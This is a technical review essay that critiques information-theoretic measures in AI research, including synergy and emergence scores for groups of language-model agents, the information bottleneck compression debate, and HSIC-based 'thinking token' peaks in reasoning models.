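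The estimator also has an offset. The published formula for intact messages is never positive. With the best possible critic, it gives −1.386 if message and action are independent and approaches 0 as the dependence becomes perfect. Unless the code adds a constant, a working link always lowers the reward, and agents whose links depend on distance could gain by staying out of range. Good task results could still justify the training method, but they wouldn't show that the added term measures the effect of messages.

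Wu and Xiao used much better tests. Each of their agents has a private state with three possible values, must choose actions that depend on its partner's state, and can send one of six tokens or stay silent. The tests require messages to carry far more information about the sender's own state than about the partner's. Once the sender's state is known, the message must also carry less than 0.01 bits about the sender's other circumstances, of which there are six in training. Performance must also drop when the channel is silent.

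The 0.01-bit limit suits a test with 10,000 episodes. At that size, the plug-in estimate is biased upward by up to about 0.0065 bits if the agents use all seven options in every state. With 1,000 episodes, the bias could reach 0.065 bits, and agents could fail the test even if their messages were unrelated to the state. The upward bias makes the test harder to pass, so a pass is convincing.

The clearest result comes from silencing the channel. Agents chose the right action for their partner's state 91% of the time with messages and 33% without them, which is chance. The states are independent, so no agent could beat 33% without information from its partner. It is therefore not a concern here that agents cut off from messages after training may do worse simply because the input is unfamiliar. Wu and Xiao also replaced messages with ones the same sender had sent in other episodes, which preserved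 each message's frequency but removed its relevance to the current episode.

A further experiment gave each agent a copy of its own last message, sometimes altered. When the copy was wrong, the agent was 23 percentage points more likely to speak at the next step. For agents trained with copies of their messages from unrelated episodes, the increase was practically zero. This is strong evidence that the agents compare the copy with the message they meant to send.

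Wu and Xiao describe the messages as self-referential and the response to a wrong copy as self-monitoring, and present both as structures relevant to consciousness. They do not claim that the agents are conscious, and they say the results don't meet the full requirements of any theory of consciousness. The tests support calling the messages self-referential only in a weak sense. A thermometer that sends its reading to a heating controller would pass all three message tests, since its signal depends on its own state, does not depend on irrelevant circumstances, and is necessary for the controller to work.

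They accept that a thermometer monitors nothing, and rely on the response to altered copies to show something more. But an engineer could program a transmitter to check an echo of its signal and resend the signal if the echo is wrong. They answer that the agents learned this check, while the transmitter's designer built it in. The behavior does arise differently in the two cases, but a learned check and a built-in one could produce identical scores on these tests.

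## Synergy and emergence in groups of agents

Measures of signaling and influence describe how one agent affects another. Some researchers make the larger claim that a group of agents has become "more than the sum of its parts". They support this claim by measuring synergy, the information about a target that several variables carry jointly but none carries alone.

Synergy is hard to isolate because comparing what two sources provide together with what they provide separately yields only the difference between synergy and redundancy, the information that both sources provide. *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) explains that researchers traditionally reported this difference as a single number and treated redundancy and synergy as mutually exclusive. Two sources with 1 bit of synergy and 1 bit of redundancy would score zero, the same as two sources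 with neither.

### Partial information decomposition

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced a method for separating the two, called partial information decomposition. It divides the information that sources X₁ and X₂ provide about a target Y into redundancy (R), the unique information that only one source provides (U₁ and U₂), and synergy (S):

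I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

The probability distribution fixes the three quantities on the left, which leaves three equations for four unknowns. Researchers therefore have to define one of the unknowns separately, and they usually choose redundancy. Synergy then follows:

S = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y) + R

Each extra bit of redundancy adds a bit of synergy.

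For each value of Y, Williams and Beer's redundancy measure finds the average amount by which each source reduces the surprise of that value and takes the smaller amount. It then averages these minimums over all values of Y. A simpler measure, minimum mutual information (MMI), is the smaller of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y).

The choice makes no difference for exclusive or (XOR), the standard example of synergy. The two advisers whose coin tosses jointly determine a third agent's action and Qian's control test are both XOR cases. Neither source provides any information alone. Redundancy cannot exceed what either source provides, so it is zero, and the synergy is 1 bit.

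### Two agents that never interact

Now suppose that two agents each start in state 0 or 1, depending on a coin toss. At the next step, each agent repeats its own state and ignores the other. A researcher takes the two current states as the sources and the pair of next states, or joint future, as the target.

The two current states together provide 2 bits about the joint future, and each provides 1 bit alone. MMI redundancy is the smaller of the two individual values, so it is 1 bit. Williams and Beer's redundancy function gives the same result, because each state provides 1 bit about every outcome: each possible pair of next states has a probability of 1/4, which rises to 1/2 given either agent's current state. The synergy is therefore 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 bit, the same as for XOR.

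Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, used this arithmetic to criticize the redundancy function. The two sources provide equal amounts of information, but about different halves of the target, so none of it is shared. They proposed that when a target copies both sources, the redundancy should equal the mutual information between the sources. That is zero for these agents, so each has 1 bit of unique information and there is no synergy.

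*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes another approach, which defines synergy directly as the most information about the target that someone could disclose without revealing anything about either source alone. The table compares the synergy, in bits, under each definition. In the AND example, the target is 1 only if two fair coins both land heads.

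| Definition | XOR | AND | Two self-repeating agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy of Williams and Beer, or MMI | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Redundancy of Harder and colleagues | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Disclosure without revealing either source | 1 | 0.311 | 1 |

The 1 bit for self-repeating agents is not evidence that they interact or coordinate, because they would produce the same 1 bit with no connection to each other. As the last row suggests, the 1 bit is still real information about the pair, since an observer can predict whether the agents will match at the next step only by knowing both current states.

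The result also holds when repetition is imperfect. If each agent repeats its state 90% of the time and switches otherwise, both the Williams and Beer function and MMI give 0.53 bits of synergy.

### Ten agents and a hidden sum

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applies the decomposition to a guessing game. In each round, ten agents each choose a number from 0 to 50, and their numbers have to add up to a hidden target. Afterward, every agent learns only whether the total was too high or too low. The agents cannot see one another's guesses and don't know how many others are playing. Riedl's (2026) web summary of the paper gives an example with a target of 55. If every agent guesses 5, the total is 50, and if every agent guesses 6, it is 60, so agents that all behave alike will alternate between undershooting and overshooting the target.

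Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. The plain prompt told agents to use binary search, guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent an invented character. The third prompt added an instruction to think about what others might guess and to complement them. Riedl calls this the theory-of-mind (ToM) condition, after the ability to reason about what others think.

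The analysis expressed each guess as a deviation from an equal share of the target and coded it as high or low. Riedl used two bins to limit the bias from short games. The three tests build on a framework that Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Greater than the parts*, reviewed:

- Pairwise synergy, which Riedl calls "emergence capacity", takes two agents' current states as the sources and their joint next state as the target, as in the self-repetition example. A group's score is the median over all pairs.
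- The macro-signal score, or "practical criterion", uses the group's error, the gap between its total and the target. It starts with the information that the current error provides about the next one, and subtracts the information that each agent's current guess provides, added up over all ten agents.
- The coalition test uses I₃, the information that three agents' current guesses provide about the group's next error. It also uses G₃, the amount by which I₃ exceeds the information from the best pair among the three.

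Several results support the claim that the groups had some collective structure. Pairwise synergy was significant in 32% of groups, and G₃ in 20%. Macro-signal scores tended to exceed those from shuffled data under all three prompts. I₃ was highest under the ToM prompt. A statistical model that used no information theory also showed lasting differences between agents in many groups, more often with personas and most often under the ToM prompt. Because Riedl randomized the prompts, the differences between conditions are good evidence that prompts change how groups behave.

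Other results don't fit a reading of synergy as coordination. Pairwise synergy was significant in 37% of groups under the plain prompt and 44% with personas, but in only 18% under the ToM prompt, where agents were asked to coordinate. The macro-signal test was also significant in the plain condition (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ after corrections, compared with 0.02 in the ToM condition). Riedl describes the plain groups as having strong synergy over time but little alignment across agents. On that account, a group can pass both tests without coordinating. Riedl nevertheless states in the web summary that both scores are significantly elevated in the ToM condition.

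One of the robustness checks can also inflate synergy, although it was intended to make the estimates more conservative. Riedl repeated the pairwise test with MMI on the grounds that MMI tends to overestimate redundancy, but in the formula for S, overestimating redundancy overestimates synergy by the same amount. MMI gives the highest redundancy possible without exceeding the information that either source provides, so it also gives the highest synergy. With MMI and a bias correction, the test was still significant in 20% of groups, but this does not rule out inflated synergy.

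### What each shuffle preserves

Riedl compared the scores with surrogate data made by shuffling the guesses. What a significant result means depends on which features of the data the shuffle preserves, and the paper describes its time-based shuffle in two ways. According to the main text, the shuffle shifts the data in time to preserve each agent's own dynamics and disrupt the alignment between agents. According to the appendix, it cuts the game into short blocks of rounds and reorders them in the same way for all agents. The table shows how these two shuffles, and a third that swaps guesses between agents, would treat agents that only repeat themselves, given a long enough record.

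| Shuffle | Preserves | Breaks | Self-repeating agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift each agent's record separately | Each agent's own dynamics | Timing between agents | Not significant |
| Reorder blocks of rounds for all agents together | Who guessed what in each round | Order in time, including each agent's own | Significant |
| Swap guesses between agents within each round | The group's total in each round | Which agent made which guess | Significant |

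Only separate shifts control for self-repetition. For the agents that repeat themselves 90% of the time, reordering blocks of two rounds leaves about half of the round-to-round steps intact, and synergy in the shuffled data falls from 0.53 to about 0.14 bits. Riedl's bias-corrected score is the observed value minus the median of the shuffled values, so these two agents would still have a synergy score of about 0.39 bits, even though they never interact.

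Riedl also removed each agent's linear trend over time. That helps if agents drift steadily toward a number, but it doesn't remove repetition or alternation. In this game, an agent's guesses are likely to depend on its earlier ones, since agents see their own past guesses and use them to choose the next one.

Another simple test would be to pair agents from different groups that had the same prompt. Such agents keep their own dynamics but cannot have affected each other, so if these pairs scored as high as real pairs, interaction would not explain the result. This matters because readers take the word "synergy" to imply interaction. The Decoder's *A new information theory framework reveals when multi-agent AI systems truly work*, for example, described it as "information that only emerges when agents interact".

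### Pooling 600 groups

About 3.5% of the groups individually passed the macro-signal test at the 5% level, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Yet when Riedl combined the p-values with Fisher's method, the combined p-value was far below 10⁻¹⁶.

Fisher's method adds up −2 ln p over all groups. For 600 groups, the expected total is 1,200 if every null hypothesis is true, and a pooled p-value of 10⁻¹⁶ requires a total of about 1,650. Riedl used 200 shuffles per group, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/201 by the usual formula, which counts the real data as one of the possible arrangements. If the 21 significant groups all had that p-value and the p-values of the other 579 were spread evenly between 0.05 and 1, the total would be about 1,198, almost exactly the 1,200 expected by chance.

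Two things could explain the far stronger published result. The nonsignificant p-values may have been generally low, with a geometric mean of about 0.29 instead of the 0.43 that an even spread gives. Alternatively, some p-values may have been exactly zero, which is possible if each p-value is the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real data. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one group in which no shuffle scored that high would make the pooled p-value zero regardless of the other 599. The appendix lists some pooled p-values as exactly 0, though rounding could also produce that.

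The first explanation has some support. After the correction for time trends, the median macro-signal score was 0.073 bits above the shuffled data, and a test of the median was significant under every prompt. These results suggest a small shift across many groups. But pooling 600 groups can also turn a small, systematic flaw in the surrogates into a very low p-value. If shuffling weakens each agent's dependence on its own past, for instance, every group will tend to score slightly above its surrogates.

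The share of significant groups does little to determine the pooled result. With a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, 3.3% of groups passed the macro-signal test, nearly the same share as with GPT-4.1, but the pooled p-value was 1.000. If the surrogates represented the null hypothesis correctly, a pooled p-value that close to 1 would be as unlikely as one equally close to 0. The high value suggests that most of the Llama groups scored lower than their shuffled data. That could easily happen when agents move together, because the macro-signal score subtracts the same shared information once for each agent.

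### Feedback that every agent shares

Every agent in a group receives the same feedback, so the agents' guesses can change together without the agents taking account of one another. Unlike an ordinary common cause, the feedback depends on all the guesses, because the referee adds them up and sends the result to each agent.

This can produce a positive macro-signal score. Suppose three agents each choose high or low by tossing a coin, and the referee announces "too high" if most chose high and "too low" otherwise. In the next round, every agent chooses low after "too high" and high after "too low". The first result determines the second, so it provides 1 bit of information about it. Each agent's first choice provides only 0.189 bits about the second result. The score is 1 − 3 × 0.189 = 0.434 bits, even though each agent responded only to the announcement.

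Three agents that repeat their own choices and ignore the feedback would also score 0.434 bits. Their majority would be the same in both rounds, and each agent would again provide 0.189 bits about it. A significant macro-signal score in the plain condition is therefore unsurprising and doesn't show which of these processes produced it.

Riedl anticipated part of this problem and built a baseline from simulated agents that follow binary search exactly. Groups of these agents oscillate and succeed only when the target is divisible by the number of agents. With the baseline's behavior removed, the median macro-signal score was 0.110 bits above the shuffled data, compared with 0.187 for the raw guesses. This makes it less likely that ordinary binary search explains the whole effect. But the simulated agents are identical and all make the same guess, so the baseline does not show what randomly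 varying agents, like the three in the example, would score.

An experiment could separate the effects of shared feedback from those of mutual adaptation by giving agents feedback recorded in an earlier game. The agents would still share the same feedback, but their guesses would no longer affect it, so they could not adapt to one another. If the scores stayed the same, mutual adaptation would not be necessary to explain them.

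### Whether synergy helped the groups

If synergy reflects useful coordination, groups with more of it should do better. Overall success did not differ significantly between the three prompts. In a regression on the first ten rounds, neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but their interaction did (p = 0.014). Riedl interprets this to mean that groups need both complementary contributions and a shared goal, which resembles findings about human teams. This is plausible, but a single interaction at that level of significance needs replication.

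A further analysis estimated that the ToM prompt raised the chance of success by about 3 percentage points through its effect on synergy. The confidence interval ran from roughly 0 to 7 points (p = 0.053). Riedl calls this result marginal in the main text but significant in the appendix. Riedl randomized the prompts but could not randomize synergy, so the estimate assumes that nothing else affects both synergy and success.

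Groups can also succeed at this game through random variation between agents, without coordinating, although Riedl writes that only complementary strategies yield success. Suppose the target is 55 and each of ten agents tosses a coin to choose between 5 and 6. The total is 55 whenever exactly five agents choose 6, which happens in 24.6% of rounds, so the group has a 94% chance of succeeding within ten rounds. Riedl's preliminary experiments fit this explanation. Making the models' output more random by raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about 50%.

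Riedl and Rosas focus more on a measure called Total Stability, which is I₃ divided by the entropy of the group's error. This ratio is an uncertainty coefficient, but the division has little effect here because the error is coded as above or below its median, so its entropy is about 1 bit. Total Stability was indistinguishable from zero under the plain and persona prompts but clearly positive under the ToM prompt (p = 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴). Riedl and Rosas conclude that the ToM prompt moved groups from chaotic behavior into a "deep basin of attraction" where collective behavior stabilizes.

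"Predictability" would be a safer name. If all ten agents alternate between 5 and 6 in step, any agent's current guess predicts the next error perfectly. Total Stability is then 1, its maximum, even though the group never reaches 55. I₃ was significant in 15.8% of Llama-3.1-8B groups, compared with 2% for GPT-4.1, but only about one Llama group in ten solved the task. Riedl attributes the high values to groups stuck swinging between too high and too low. A high I₃ alone therefore does not show that a group has aligned on its goal.

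Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. The table gives the range of success rates across the three prompts and the pooled p-value for each measure.

| Model | Success | Pairwise synergy | Macro-signal score | I₃ | G₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.5–14% | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53–61% | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60–75% | 0.000 | 0.662 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
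| Qwen3 | 51–71% | 0.000 | 0.0002 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

Pairwise synergy is the only measure that was significant for every model, including the one whose groups nearly always failed. It also gives 1 bit to two agents that never interact. The pooled macro-signal test was not significant for Gemini, which had the highest success rates, although tests of the median score were strongly significant in two of its three conditions. G₃ tracks success better than the other measures, but with four models this could easily be chance.

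The agents' written reasoning is a different kind of evidence. Under the ToM prompt, agents wrote about what others might guess, so the instruction affected how they reasoned. However, an agent could think about its teammates without understanding how to complement them. One agent expected its teammates to guess just below and just above its own number and so "box in this mystery number". That would make sense if each agent were searching for the number itself, but here their guesses had to add up to it.

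Riedl acknowledges that synergy is difficult to establish from small samples, that the results come from a single task, and that the pairwise test misses synergy among larger groups. The paper does not claim that a group outperforms a single agent, that the time-lagged measures establish causes, or that synergy implies sophisticated cognition or consciousness. Riedl also argues that no single measure is enough and that the combination of tests supports the conclusion. Combining tests helps when they can fail for different reasons, but self-repetition can raise both pairwise synergy and the macro-signal score, so agreement between those two adds little evidence.

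### The case for a common framework

Riedl and Rosas argue that researchers who claim emergence or synergy in AI systems should define it with partial information decomposition. Their call for a common definition is reasonable, because researchers use "synergy" for interactions inside a neural network, for the advantage of a team over its members, and for the benefit of working with an AI assistant, which makes their claims hard to compare. Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behavior is emergent "only if it carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes", and describe this as a precise, falsifiable criterion.

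They also concede that some of the properties researchers want from a decomposition are incompatible, so no version is best everywhere, and the choice has to depend on the data and the problem. The researcher must also choose the parts, the target and the timescale. In the self-repetition example, the choice of redundancy function alone changes the synergy from 1 bit to 0. The criterion can therefore be tested only after the researcher has fixed and justified these choices.

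The words "only if" make synergy a necessary condition for emergence, but Riedl and Rosas later treat it as sufficient. They write that positive scores in the guessing game confirm emergence, and that the criterion requires only synergy above zero. The self-repetition example does not contradict the necessary condition, which allows a system to have synergy without being emergent. But if synergy were sufficient, two unconnected agents would count as an emergent system under the redundancy functions used in the guessing-game study. The pairwise test also fails to match the stated criterion because its target is the agents' own joint future, not a task-relevant outcome.

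Riedl and Rosas extend the argument to teams of a person and an AI system, using an earlier study in which people answered questions alone and then with AI. People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone. Riedl and Rosas reason that the AI provided almost no information about the outcome on those questions. If so, neither redundancy nor unique information from the AI can explain the improvement, so they attribute it to synergy.

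The weak step is inferring that an AI provided almost no information because it could not solve a question. An AI's answer can contain the right method and an arithmetic mistake, and on a multiple-choice question, a reliably wrong answer rules out an option. However, Riedl and Rosas report that the original study also estimated a formal decomposition and found positive synergy, which is more direct evidence than the argument from unsolved questions.

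They also count it as synergy if the AI merely brings out knowledge that the person already had. The mathematical definitions do not always include such cases. Suppose a program shows every user the same message, "check your work", and many users then correct mistakes they would otherwise have missed. Because the message never varies, it has no entropy and cannot carry information, alone or jointly with anything else. The synergy is therefore zero under every definition in the table above, so an improvement in performance is not enough to establish synergy.

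Riedl and Rosas respond to the objection that simpler measures would be enough by saying that they don't want to replace those measures. They value the decomposition mainly as a vocabulary for describing what each one captures. This is the most convincing part of their case, because the difference between redundancy and synergy is real even when researchers disagree on how to measure it.

Following their reporting guidelines would also expose many of the problems in the guessing-game study. Researchers would have to rule out shared cues and dependence on the past, state what each shuffle preserves and destroys, and avoid drawing causal conclusions from observed synergy alone. The guidelines also recommend a second redundancy measure, from a different family, that can disagree with the first. The two functions in the guessing-game study both give 1 bit for self-repeating agents, so they cannot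 disagree in that case.

The guidelines also recommend checking the whole analysis on examples with known answers. In one of these, UNQ, two independent sources each provide their own part of the target. This is the same as the self-repetition example. Riedl and Rosas include it because MMI and BROJA give different results on it. BROJA is a redundancy function that assigns the information to each source as unique and gives zero synergy.

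## Mutual information inside neural networks

Researchers also measure mutual information inside a single model. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's numbers. The list of numbers a layer produces for an input is its representation of that input. Representations are harder to work with than messages or actions, because their numbers are continuous and there may be thousands of them.

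### Whether networks compress during training

The best-known dispute about such measurements began with the information bottleneck theory. In this theory, a good representation T keeps whatever in the input X helps predict the label Y and discards the rest. Formally, it minimizes I(X;T) − β I(T;Y), where β sets how much prediction matters relative to compression.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tested the information bottleneck theory on small networks that had to sort strings of 12 binary digits into two classes. All 4,096 possible strings were equally likely. The hidden neurons used tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1. To calculate mutual information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal bins and treated the combination of bins across a layer's neurons as the layer's state.

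Training appeared to have two phases. First, I(T;Y) rose quickly as the network fitted the labels. Then I(X;T) fell slowly for most of the training. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this second phase compression and attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts a network using small random batches of examples. They also believed that compression was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting", which would explain why trained networks do well on examples they have never seen.

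Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) argued in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* that none of this holds in general. They found a compression phase with tanh but not with ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The ReLU networks still did well on new examples (*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, 2025). In a later journal version, Saxe and colleagues reproduced the compression phase with a training method that uses all the data at every step, so random batches could not be the cause. They also found that networks do discard information irrelevant to the task, but while they fit the labels rather than in a separate phase afterward.

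*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that binning, which both groups had relied on, was a more basic problem. These networks are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same representation. H(T|X) is therefore zero, and I(X;T) equals H(T). Because tanh never gives the same output for two different numbers, a tanh network almost always gives different inputs different representations, even in layers with few neurons. The true mutual information therefore cannot fall during training. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, it stays at 12 bits. If the inputs are continuous, it is infinite, for the same reason that a robot with exact movements has infinite empowerment.

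### One neuron and two bin widths

An example with a single neuron shows what the binned values measure. Goldfeld and colleagues trained the neuron to separate the input 3 from the inputs −3, −1 and 1. Its output is approximately tanh(w(x − 2.3)), where x is the input and the weight w starts at zero and grows during training. The table gives the mutual information, in bits, between input and output, assuming the four inputs are equally likely.

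| Weight w | Outputs for −3, −1, 1 and 3 | True value | 30 bins | 4 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.49, −0.32, −0.13, 0.07 | 2 | 2 | 0.811 |
| 0.5 | −0.99, −0.93, −0.57, 0.34 | 2 | 2 | 0.811 |
| 1 | −0.99995, −0.997, −0.86, 0.60 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.811 |
| 2 | −1.000, −1.000, −0.989, 0.885 | 2 | 0.811 | 0.811 |

With 30 bins, the neuron seems to gain information and then compress it, while with 4 bins it seems to gain information without ever compressing it. Neither pattern is correct, because the four outputs all differ as soon as the weight is above zero. (The outputs shown as −1.000 differ in later decimal places.) Narrower bins delay the apparent compression, and with 20,000 bins the value at w = 1 is still 2 bits.

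As the weight grows, tanh maps the three inputs that share a label closer to −1, so their outputs cluster. The binned value falls when several of these outputs land in the same bin, so it measures clustering at a resolution set by the bin width. Goldfeld and colleagues recalculated the binned values for the original network and found that the values approached the constant 12 bits (8.3 nats) as the bins shrank. A later review, *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), concludes that binned values reveal more about the estimator and the dataset than about the true mutual information.

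Goldfeld and colleagues also added a little random noise to every neuron, which allows mutual information to change. Small amounts did not affect performance. A network that classified handwritten digits made an average of 50 errors both without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.05, but 2,200 at 0.5. When they added slight noise to the network from the 2017 study, mutual information fell during training as the representations clustered. With more noise, it hardly fell, although the representations still clustered. The noise level, like the bin width, must therefore be part of the definition of what is being measured.

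The noisy networks are evidence against the claim that compression prevents overfitting. When Goldfeld and colleagues constrained the weights so that few neurons reached the flat ends of tanh, both clustering and compression disappeared. Test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% for the unconstrained network, and the error on new data no longer rose late in training. The one-point difference could be chance, but the constrained network generalized well without compressing, which is a counterexample to the claim that good generalization requires compression. Goldfeld and colleagues also found compression in a network with no activation function, so tanh saturation isn't the only cause.

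The original measurements tracked clustering, but binning fails even as a measure of clustering when layers are large. In the digit classifier, just two bins per neuron gave a value close to ln 10,000 in every layer throughout training, because nearly all of the 10,000 test images had their own pattern of bins. The same ceiling limits estimates for documents and their summaries.

### Where the debate stands

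Recent papers still describe the question as unsettled. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) attributes the inconsistent findings to estimators that are sensitive to their settings, and suggests that compression may be an artifact of activation functions such as tanh. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) considers many earlier analyses unreliable, even on whether a compression phase exists. It studies networks whose neurons have only two possible outputs, which makes the mutual information finite. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that one estimator designed for image networks did not scale to the widths of standard architectures. *Learning is Forgetting* applies the two-phase theory to the training of language models, but acknowledges work that questions how general the theory is.

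I(X;T) does not fall during training in a deterministic tanh network. That part of the dispute is settled, and a better estimator would not change it. Researchers still don't know whether clustering helps networks generalize, or how much information is lost in networks that can lose it. ReLU networks can lose information because ReLU turns every negative number into zero, which can give two inputs the same representation. Saxe and colleagues saw a compression phase in tanh networks but not in ReLU networks, even though ReLU networks are better able to discard information.

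### Peaks at "Wait" and "So"

A more recent claim concerns reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, report that a model's mutual information with the correct answer jumps at a few tokens, often words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "So". They call these "thinking tokens". (The first author is Chen Qian. The experiment on betting agents was by a different researcher, Cheng Qian.)

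Qian and colleagues gave 100 competition math problems to six reasoning models and recorded the last layer's representation at each of about 500 tokens per problem. They also fed the reference answer into the model and recorded its representation. In the conference version of the paper, they specify that this answer includes the worked solution as well as the final result. They then calculated a score for each token from the two representations.

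A token counts as a peak if its score exceeds the upper quartile by more than 1.5 times the distance between the lower and upper quartiles. Between 0.5% and 4.8% of tokens were peaks, depending on the model. These rates are not surprising in themselves, because 0.35% of values from a normal distribution would exceed the threshold, as would 4.8% of values from an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail. The existence of peaks is therefore weak evidence of special moments in the reasoning, and the claim that there are such moments depends mostly on which tokens are peaks.

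### The Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion

Because mutual information is hard to calculate for long lists of numbers, Qian and colleagues used the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) as a substitute. It measures dependence through similarities between samples:

1. Collect n paired samples of X and Y.
2. For every two samples, calculate how similar their X values are with a kernel, exp(−distance²/2σ²). The result is 1 for identical values and approaches 0 as the distance grows. Do the same for Y.
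3. Center both tables of similarities, so that every row and column averages zero.
4. Multiply the two tables entry by entry, add up the products and divide by (n − 1)².

HSIC is high if samples with similar X values also tend to have similar Y values. With this kernel and unlimited data, HSIC, like mutual information, is zero only if X and Y are independent. But HSIC is not in bits, and its size depends on the kernel width σ. Suppose X is a fair coin coded as 0 or 1, and Y copies it either always or 90% of the time.

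| Relation | Mutual information | HSIC, σ = 0.1 | HSIC, σ = 1 | HSIC, σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y always copies X | 1 bit | 0.25 | 0.039 | 0.000006 |
| Y copies X 90% of the time | 0.531 bits | 0.16 | 0.025 | 0.000004 |

HSIC ranks the two relations correctly when both are measured at the same kernel width. The ranking can reverse when the widths differ. For example, the imperfect copy at σ = 0.1 scores four times as high as the perfect copy at σ = 1. Coding the coin as 0 or 10 has the same effect on HSIC as dividing σ by ten, but it leaves mutual information unchanged. HSIC scores from two models are therefore comparable only if their representations have similar scales relative to the kernel width.

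The published averages suggest that the estimates don't measure amounts of information. A 70-billion-parameter Llama reasoning model averages 0.06, while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model averages 3.30. Across all the models, including the ordinary language models used for comparison, the averages range from 0.04 to 4.04. If these were amounts of information, the smaller model's representations would contain about 55 times as much information about the answers as the larger model's. A difference in scale is a much more plausible explanation.

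Reasoning models also scored 1.5 to 2.6 times as high as the ordinary models they were paired with. Qian and colleagues interpret this as more information relevant to correct reasoning, but the scores could equally be higher because training changed the scale of the representations. They also compared how far each model's peaks rise above its median, in units of that model's spread, which removes much of the problem of scale. By this measure, reasoning models had higher peaks in all five pairs, though the difference was under 5% in two of them.

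The averages also don't match the printed formula. Kernel similarities lie between 0 and 1, so the formula cannot give a result above 1, but six of the ten published averages are higher. The actual calculation must have included some other scaling.

### What the samples are

HSIC needs many pairs of X and Y, just as mutual information needs a joint distribution. One token's representation and one answer's representation make a single pair, and with n = 1 the formula divides by zero. Qian and colleagues do not say in the paper or its appendix what the n samples are.

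The samples could be the 100 problems, with the representation at token 50 of each solution paired with that problem's answer. This would come closest to the paper's claim, but it would give one curve for all the problems, and Qian and colleagues plot a separate curve for each. The samples could instead be the coordinates of the two representations, with the first number in one paired with the first number in the other, and so on. A later study that follows their implementation subsamples 512 coordinates from each representation, which fits this second reading.

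If the coordinates are the samples, the score measures how closely the pattern of numbers at one token matches the pattern for the answer. This match can be close even when the two share no mutual information. Suppose a model had exactly the same representation before every "Wait", whatever the problem. That representation would have no mutual information with the answer, but if it resembled the representations of worked solutions in general, the score would still peak at every "Wait". This is a realistic concern because worked solutions contain many words like "So" and "Let".

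With little work, a researcher could use surrogate data to test whether the mutual information peaks reflect information about the correct answer. The test would compare each solution with the reference answer to a different problem. If the peaks stayed at the same tokens and the same height, they would not reflect that information.

Some of the published peaks fit the resemblance reading. For the model QwQ-32B, frequent peak tokens include "To", "the" and "we", which have little to do with reflection. On medical questions they include "She", "He", "Perform" and "Admin". The last two could begin treatments named in the answers, such as "Administer antibiotics".

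### What the theorems add up

Qian and colleagues connect the peaks to accuracy with two theorems about the sum

Σ I(y; hⱼ | h₁, …, hⱼ₋₁)

where y is the correct answer and hⱼ is the representation at token j. Each term counts only what token j adds to the earlier tokens, so the sum is the total information that all the representations provide about the answer. The first theorem, a version of a standard result called Fano's inequality, gives a lower limit on the error rate. The second gives an upper limit of half of H(y) minus the sum, in bits. Both limits fall as the sum rises.

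The plotted scores are computed separately for each token, without conditioning on earlier tokens. Even if they were true mutual information, they would not add up to the sum in the theorems. Suppose the answer is "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and each of 500 tokens reveals it. The separate values total 500 bits, but the sum in the theorems is 1 bit because the tokens after the first add no information. A peak in the plot therefore need not raise the sum. The total can also be too low, as in the exclusive-or examples, where two tokens reveal the answer only in combination. Both separate values are then zero, but the sum in the theorems is 1 bit.

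The terms in the theorems might not peak late. The models ran without random sampling, so every representation is a function of the problem. If the first representation is different for every problem, as representations in a tanh network are for every input, it already determines the correct answer. The first term then equals H(y), and all later terms are zero.

The second theorem would then put the error rate at zero, although the models do make mistakes. The discrepancy arises because the proof assumes a guesser that makes the best possible use of the representations, which a real model may not do. In the conference version, Qian and colleagues add that the sum has a fixed upper limit and that long reasoning can accumulate noise. They reasonably present the theorems as insight into a possible connection, but the theorems are not evidence that the plotted peaks reduce errors.

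### Whether the words matter

The best evidence that thinking tokens matter comes from an intervention in which Qian and colleagues set these tokens' probabilities to zero so that models couldn't generate them. Accuracy on math problems fell substantially, while blocking the same number of randomly chosen other tokens had little or no effect. This result doesn't depend on HSIC, so it is good evidence that models reason worse without thinking tokens even if the HSIC scores have nothing to do with information.

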